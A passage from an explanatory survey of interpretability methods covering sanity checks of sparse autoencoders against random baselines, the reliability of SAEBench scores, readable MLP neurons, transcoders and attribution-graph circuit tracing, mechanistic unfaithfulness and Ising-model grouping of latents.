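Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so with five latents the trained SAE is 0.349 above chance and the Soft-Frozen Decoder is 0.223 above, about two-thirds as much. The editing score is the average of one score for changing the target fact and another for leaving other facts alone. Making no edit would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging about 0.5, so the Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is barely better than no edit. On layer 19, even the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512, so the small gap between it and the baselines there shows mainly that none of them could do the task.

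The Soft-Frozen Decoder does match the trained SAE on editing at layer 12, but it is less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f the direction of a feature at right angles to it. The rule allows the latent to move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to reach it exactly. That is correct, but a latent can still learn a large part of the feature's direction.

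They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the cosine with f at 0.31. The SAE still scored 0.681 on editing, so this test evidently doesn't require decoder directions that closely match the model's features. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was trained without restriction throughout.

Randomising the encoder lowers interpretability more. Only about 30 percent of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7, so the interpretability test can detect when chance determines what latents respond to. The Frozen Encoder's probing score of 0.638 is probably due largely to selection, because among more than 70,000 random directions, a few are bound to align somewhat with any given concept.

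### The test with 3,200 known features

The artificial test in which a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of 3,200 features comes from the same study. The features were random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

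When all features were equally common, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of them, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent. When the features' frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the top 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, so an SAE that finds only those still finds much of what is present in a typical activation. This fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for common features.

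The test also has very many features for its number of dimensions. According to a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, identifying which k of M features are present takes at least about k × ln(M/k) dimensions. The test would need 20 × ln(160), or 101, and has only 100. For an SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B, the rule gives 981, well below the 2,304 dimensions available. The researchers expected a more realistic test to be harder, because real features are correlated. But by this measure their test was already harder than Gemma, if Gemma's features are about as numerous and as sparse as the SAE's latents. The failure of three SAE types is still real, since the TopK results show that the directions could be found. However, TopK's advantage did not hold on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

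### How reliable the benchmarks are

A score on which random dictionaries do well may simply be a poor score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Four of them measure interpretability, causal editing and sparse probing, with a second version of probing, called sae-probes, that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The other two measure how selectively a researcher can damage a classifier by deleting latents:

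- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. The score is the amount of bias that disappears when the researcher deletes the latents most associated with gender.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as one for a profession, and compares the damage with the damage to classifiers for other professions.

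Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. For one-latent probing, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. That is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the sanity checks, although those figures are less noisy because they are averages over three runs. The larger version of the test needs a difference of only 0.004. TPP with 50 deleted latents was close to useless, because the average score was 0.094 and a difference had to reach 0.083 to be reliable.

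Scores should also improve as an SAE trains, but SCR and TPP with 500 deleted latents got worse. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random seeds, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, the best variant was different for each seed.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, with hierarchies and correlations among them. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs roughly by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP with ten deleted latents and −0.64 for SCR with 500 deleted latents. Even with ten, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

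Probing also had a weakness, because its accuracy reached a ceiling early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE classified single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Whether the fault lies with the SAEs or the scores

Much of the case for SAEs rests on these scores, so the random baselines weaken it even if the SAEs themselves are sound. Finding a latent that is easy to describe and good at detecting a concept is no longer strong evidence that the model has a corresponding feature. A developer who reports such results for a new type of SAE should also report the results for a partly random version.

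These results don't show that training teaches an SAE almost nothing. Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than every baseline and do better on most of the other tests, even though those tests can miss large differences in quality. The sanity-checks paper reports that one SAE reached most of its final accuracy in the first 5 percent of training, while its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and suggests that SAEs may mostly make small adjustments to random directions. But about half of the latents in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues recurred in nearly every run, so those latents must have moved far from their random starting directions.

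*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, which seems right. But better versions of the same scores would still leave out curved features. The artificial features in both studies are all straight, and the probing tasks test whether a concept is present, not where an input lies along a curve. An SAE could do very well on them while splitting the years or the character count across dozens of unconnected latents.

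### Circuits built from neurons

A random dictionary is a weak baseline for a sparse autoencoder. The model's own MLP neurons are a stronger one because the model computes with them, they involve no reconstruction error, and they don't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size or seed.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents as parts of circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The behaviour was choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured it by m, the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they held every unit outside it at its average value and computed

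faithfulness = (m with circuit only − m with nothing) / (m of full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit's units at their averages. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A better method for estimating which units matter closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

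The SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, so the comparison did not penalise SAEs for what they leave out. But the task is narrow, covering a single grammatical distinction in four sentence patterns with 40 test pairs each. The comparison also did not measure whether 200 neurons are as easy to understand as 200 latents.

### How readable single neurons are

The usual objection to neurons is that each one responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this is mostly untrue of modern models. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

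By contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things because they branch out to related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on judgements about whether such a neuron has one job or two and how many weak activations to count, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

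The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of this judgement with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Under the scaling rule used earlier, that increase corresponds to losing over 40 percent of the training compute. As a rough comparison, the Gemma Scope SAE discussed earlier raised the loss of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, by 3.7 percent.

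Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model using these descriptions could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles a passage that activates the neuron. In a harder simulation test, they deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on later computation.

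A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushed the model towards "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

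They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to it. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models through their neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Objections and a study of 23 models

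However, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important to a concept consistently respond to other concepts too, though each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths. If one concept activates a neuron weakly and another strongly, a researcher who looks only at strong activations will think the neuron has one meaning. The two sets of results may therefore describe different parts of the same neurons' behaviour. The loss measurements suggest that weak activations usually matter little, but an average over ordinary text can hide rare cases where they matter a lot.

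Even if neurons are readable, they can't fully replace SAEs, because many SAEs describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, readable neurons aren't evidence against superposition in the residual stream, or vice versa. The argument relies partly on toy models, and its claim about trained transformers is a prediction.

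The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons are needed on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent.

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token still rises about twentyfold. The same happens in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

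| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed in a model of similar size to the largest Granite. Their circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and everything outside it can stay at its average, whereas keeping the loss low requires preserving the model's predictions for every kind of text. So a short list of neurons can explain one narrow behaviour, but explaining everything the model does with a token takes a much longer list, which grows with the size of the model.

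inneratom-ai also questions how far the original 7.8 percent applies beyond the experts. The Goodfire measurement left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. If the researchers instead rank all the neurons together, it needs 12 percent. Part of the apparent neatness of expert neurons may come from the way such models sort tokens before the neurons see them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has reported that check for the Goodfire model, where an expert's tokens have less in common.

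### Curves spread over many neurons

All these studies test whether single neurons are readable. A curve spread over many neurons may not be visible in any one of them, even when every neuron is perfectly readable.

Suppose a model represents the months on a circle, with January at 0° and each later month 30° further round. Neurons in current models can take negative values, so two are enough to represent the whole circle, one with the value cos θ and the other sin θ, where θ is the month's angle. The first neuron is positive from November to March and negative from May to September. A researcher would correctly label its poles "winter months" and "summer months" (in the northern hemisphere), and could predict its value exactly. But it has the same value in March as in November, and the circle appears only in a plot of both neurons.

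With more neurons, the circle can also break into narrow pieces, as it does in an SAE. Imagine 24 neurons that add vectors spaced evenly around a circle, with only the nearest two active at any position. Each neuron has a short, accurate description, and setting the other 22 (92 percent of the total) to zero changes nothing. These neurons would pass the sparsity and description tests of Tigges and colleagues, who name manifolds as one possible alternative to neurons as the unit of meaning. Their tests can show that neurons are useful units, but they can't rule out a larger shape.

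Describing neurons one at a time can miss structure in the group, as with the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Good descriptions of all 28 might help a researcher guess that the model represents numbers on circles, but finding the circles would still require analyzing how the neurons' outputs combine.

Neurons have one advantage over SAE latents, which is that they are part of the model's own computation. If 24 neurons divide a curve into pieces, every researcher who studies that model will find the same pieces. When an SAE divides the curve, the sparsity penalty may have created the divisions, and training with another seed could put them elsewhere. But some computations with curves, such as line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also depend on attention, which an analysis of MLP neurons leaves out.

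## Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from the activations at one point in a model, so its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with them. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that SAEs are therefore likely to find features of the activations, which help describe how the data is distributed, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. Transcoders partly address this objection because they imitate a step of the computation.

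### Structure that the model does not use

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x and y, which lie on a complicated curve in all of its data, but the model processes x and y independently. Its activations will still lie on a curve because they are transformations of the inputs, and someone who finds that curve may think the model uses it in its computation.

Even if the model uses a curve, an SAE may divide it in the wrong places. In another example from Chughtai and Bushnaq, an SAE covers a curve with 500 latents, while the later layers use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely along a few crucial stretches. The activations alone don't show where those stretches are.

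In a third example, ten neurons together approximate x². The MLP's output weights use only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values, and the other nine are by-products. An SAE trained on the neurons will probably find several directions, but not the one the output weights use. If a layer performs thousands of such calculations in overlapping sets of neurons, these wrong directions may look interpretable, because each tends to fire on inputs related to one calculation.

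Several commenters thought these examples didn't justify the title. They argued that researchers can often check whether a model uses a feature by changing it and watching the output, and that a list of the concepts in a model would be valuable even if the model combines them differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument. But they replied that working out the model's features from its later computations is the whole task, so a method that leaves this step for afterwards hasn't solved the problem.

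A transcoder avoids part of the x² problem because its target is the MLP's output, which the nine unused directions never reach. It still has the problem with curves. One commenter imagined an MLP that rotates a plane in which the data lies on a curve. The rotation treats all points alike, so the curve plays no part in the computation, but a transcoder would still assign different latents to different stretches of it. For a circle, it could learn 24 latents that each detect one angle and write the rotated angle, for the same reason that an SAE tiles the circle. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that ordinary transcoders have problems similar to those of SAEs.

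### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

In their 2024 study, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, reported a clearer advantage. They trained both on the MLPs of small open models and also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

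ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b

To score a latent, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of it and then used the description to pick out the texts that activate it. The researchers also measured how much the model's loss rose when they inserted each dictionary. These are the results with 32 active latents:

| Model | Correct, SAE | Correct, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
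|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The two advantages have different causes. On Pythia-160M, transcoders without the skip connection were nearly as easy to interpret, at 78.7 percent, but raised the loss by 1.23 percent, more than the SAE did. The improvement in accuracy therefore comes from W_skip, a dense matrix that no latent describes. In the rotation example, W_skip could perform the whole rotation with no latents active. The circle would stay in one piece, but nobody could discover it by reading the latents.

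Interpretability scores are also weak evidence by themselves, because partly random dictionaries score well on them. Skip transcoders and SAEs performed about equally well on sparse probing. Absorption, which sparsity causes, was about as common in both, though the measurements were noisy.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give better evidence in *Sparse Transformer* because they used a model whose true vectors are known. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on any token, so each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest decoder direction averaged 0.709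 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

The transcoder has an easier task because it receives the input that determines which neurons fire, whereas the SAE has to infer this from an output of only 256 numbers. The transcoder also has almost exactly the same form as the MLP, so a solution with no error was available, but training fell well short of it. Since all the true vectors are separate directions, the test can't show how transcoders treat curves.

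### How circuit tracing works

Researchers can link the transcoders for all layers to trace how a model arrives at an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's version of this method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To find out, the researchers:

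1. **Replace the MLPs.** They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The language model with these latents in place of its MLPs is the replacement model.
2. **Add the error.** For this one prompt, they calculate the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, at every token and layer, and add it back as a constant. These constants are called error nodes.
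3. **Freeze attention.** They fix how much each token draws from each earlier token, along with the factors that rescale activations, at their values in the original model.
4. **Trace linear effects.** With those values fixed, everything between one latent's output and another's input is linear. The effect of latent s on latent t is a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t.
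5. **Prune the result.** They keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. What remains is an attribution graph.

The effects arriving at a latent add up to the score that its threshold applies to. Suppose that a "say Austin" latent receives 3 from "Texas" latents, 1 from "say a capital" latents and 1 from error nodes. Texas then supplies 60 percent of its input. If "Dallas" latents supply half of the input to the "Texas" latents, the path from Dallas through Texas carries 30 percent. In general, if the matrix A holds the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs, the influence along paths of every length is

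B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes by roughly a factor of ten. The researchers then group by hand the latents with similar roles into "supernodes".

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route and the direct one both contribute to the answer.

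A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap is good evidence for the intermediate step because it changed the original model's answer predictably. Agreement between two directly connected latents would be much weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such tests are nearly bound to succeed, since they measure the same linear effects used to build the graph.

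### How much the graphs explain

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. A transcoder for a smaller 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5 percent.

Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50 percent of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. With error nodes and frozen attention, the outputs match exactly, but only because the researchers added back whatever the replacement missed.

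Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on those additions. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Transcoders that write only to their own layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

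The similar completeness scores suggest that the cross-layer version gains mainly from shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If errors leave 80% of the input intact at each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps (0.8^2.3). If they leave 78%, about 40% survives 3.7 steps (0.78^3.7). Both results are close to the actual replacement scores. The shorter paths count as an improvement only if the original model also takes so few steps.

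Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes, but say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In one failure, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A safety audit would most need the method to work on unusual inputs like this. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem with the method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

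Broader tests of the graphs gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and its replacement, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged substantially in later layers. They also often had to set latents to negative values to change an output, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

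### Frozen attention and silent latents

Circuit tracing fixes the attention patterns, so its graphs don't show why the model moved information from one token to another. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that attention selected that token because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

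One proposal is to trace attention through pairs of latents. Before normalisation, the attention score between two tokens is xᵀWy, where x and y are their activations and W is a matrix belonging to the attention head. If each activation is a sum of latents' contributions, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of latents, one from each token. A term could link "the current word is Aunt" to "the previous word was Aunt". But 100 active latents at each token give 10,000 pairs for every head, and the computation may be spread across several heads.

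Kamath and colleagues studied attention attribution later in 2025, but it has not yet become standard in open software. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and calls attention attribution an important next step, but its library still freezes attention. The study of line breaking in Haiku did explain some attention heads, by comparing whole curves instead of tracing pairs of latents.

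Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents. In Haiku, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a person, a researcher needs to know why these latents did not fire, but the graph includes only latents that did. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

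Each graph covers a single prompt. A more general circuit would have to come from the fixed weights between latents, but many of those weights are interference between latents that never fire together. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so selecting the largest can miss important circuits.

### The same output by a different computation

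A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still compute it differently. This is called mechanistic unfaithfulness, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates it with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly this solution, with two latents for each position in the list. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The network processes this repeated input like any other, so the correct solution needs three active latents for it. The transcoder instead learned a single latent that detected the repeated input and produced the whole output, while the three ordinary latents shifted so that they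 no longer fired on it.

The sparsity penalty causes this the same way it causes absorption, but the consequences are worse because the explanation of the computation is now false. Suppose the memorising latent adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input (1, 1, 1), this correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

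Olah therefore tried penalising differences in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. This removed the memorising latent, but the ordinary latents for those three positions were still slightly wrong. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably blurs it.

Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model's computation even more, because their latents can skip whole layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer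 latents. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps separate.

The penalty encourages this shortcut. Anthropic's version depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder directions. If a latent writes equally strongly to four layers, this vector is √4 = 2 times as long as it would be for one layer, whereas the vectors of four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length 4 times as long. The penalty is therefore lower when an early latent writes to many layers than when new latents activate along the way.

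Two measurements suggest that this happens in language models too. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

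The two methods can also lead to different explanations. Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they don't seem specific to the memorised text. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

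Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct. The remedy they suggest, penalising each decoder direction separately, is also unproven. One commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Still, Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hides this reinforcement.

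### Open tools in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now do most of this. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users test them by changing latents. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it with per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They describe their study as the largest of such circuits in open models so far.

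One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to represent the next word before producing it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found latents for "accountant" that promoted "an". Across the models that answered such prompts correctly, setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five helped models that had failed, while multiplying random latents did not. The method also produced a negative result on rhyming couplets, where even the larger models seldom prepared for the rhyme far in advance, unlike Haiku in the Anthropic study.

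Training a cross-layer transcoder is harder. Draye and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and to their knowledge their software is the first open software that can train one for a model of that size. The transcoder has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Each latent needs a decoder direction for its own layer and every later one, so the transcoder has 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoder matrices, each with 65,536 × 2,048 entries. Including the encoders, it has about 20 billion parameters, while the model it describes has about one billion. Across this model and GPT-2, their transcoders explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8.

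### Limits that transcoders inherit

Transcoders split concepts as SAEs do, because they also use fixed directions and sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all twelve. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. Researchers repair the splitting by hand, grouping related latents into supernodes one prompt at a time, but the grouping depends on their judgement.

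Haiku's arithmetic illustrates this for curved features. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some latents respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, while others track the approximate size of the sum. Other research describes addition in language models in terms of circles, much as Feucht and colleagues did for Llama. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions largely compatible, but acknowledge that some of their less interpretable latents may be artefacts of the periodic representation. Olah classifies manifolds as a problem of simplicity, similar to the "complexity tax" in the line-breaking study.

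Transcoders also have reconstruction error, which does more damage here because it accumulates along a path. They ease the problem that Chughtai and Bushnaq raised, since transcoder latents at least have to help predict what an MLP does, and a researcher can follow one latent's effect on another without going through the neurons. But they introduce the risk of a false mechanism, which low reconstruction error can't rule out. Cross-layer transcoders increase that risk by making it easy to skip steps, so the intermediate steps in a graph need to be tested in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

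## Redesigned methods and what they recover

Transcoders keep two assumptions that could explain why SAEs split curves: each latent has one fixed direction, and each active latent adds to the sparsity penalty. Several groups have built methods that drop one of these assumptions or another, such as the one-step encoder. If dropping an assumption recovers structure that SAEs lose, that assumption helped cause the failure.

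### Grouping latents by when they fire

The smallest change is to keep the SAE but stop reading its latents one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues search for groups of latents with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. For each token, they record only whether a latent fires (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and then fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

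where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other when all the others stay fixed. The odds that j fires are then e^(4J) times as high when i fires as when it doesn't. A coupling of 0.5 makes them 7.4 times as high, and a coupling of −0.5 cuts them to about a seventh.

Holding the other latents fixed matters because two latents can fire together without being directly related. In recipes, for example, latents for oven temperatures and for the colour of food might often fire together. If a cooking latent explains the overlap, the coupling between those two should be close to zero.

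The signs of the couplings between latents indicate how an SAE represents a curve. In compact capture, a few latents fire together everywhere on the curve, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, each latent fires on a different part of the curve, as when 24 latents divide up a circle, and the couplings are negative because the others are off when one fires. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues propose averaging the signs, which gives a value near 1 for compact capture and near −1 for shattering.

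This summary can make a compact group look diluted, as the four-latent clock shows. Right and up often fire together, but right and left never do. On ordinary text, where the concept is usually absent, four of the six pairs would have positive couplings and two would have negative ones, for an average of 0.33. The search for groups avoids this problem because it looks for sets of latents with strong couplings, regardless of sign.

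Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. This can work when latents cover overlapping parts of a circle. If 12 latents are evenly spaced around it, for example, each has a cosine of 0.87 with the next. The method fails when there are fewer latents or gaps between them. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down all describe the same circle, but neighboring ones have a cosine of 0 and opposite ones have a cosine of −1.

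Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, using the three most relevant latents for each of the concepts colours, weekdays and temperature. Decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate the three sets. Ising couplings separated them clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The test supports grouping latents by activity, but it used only nine latents, chosen using labels, and doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary.

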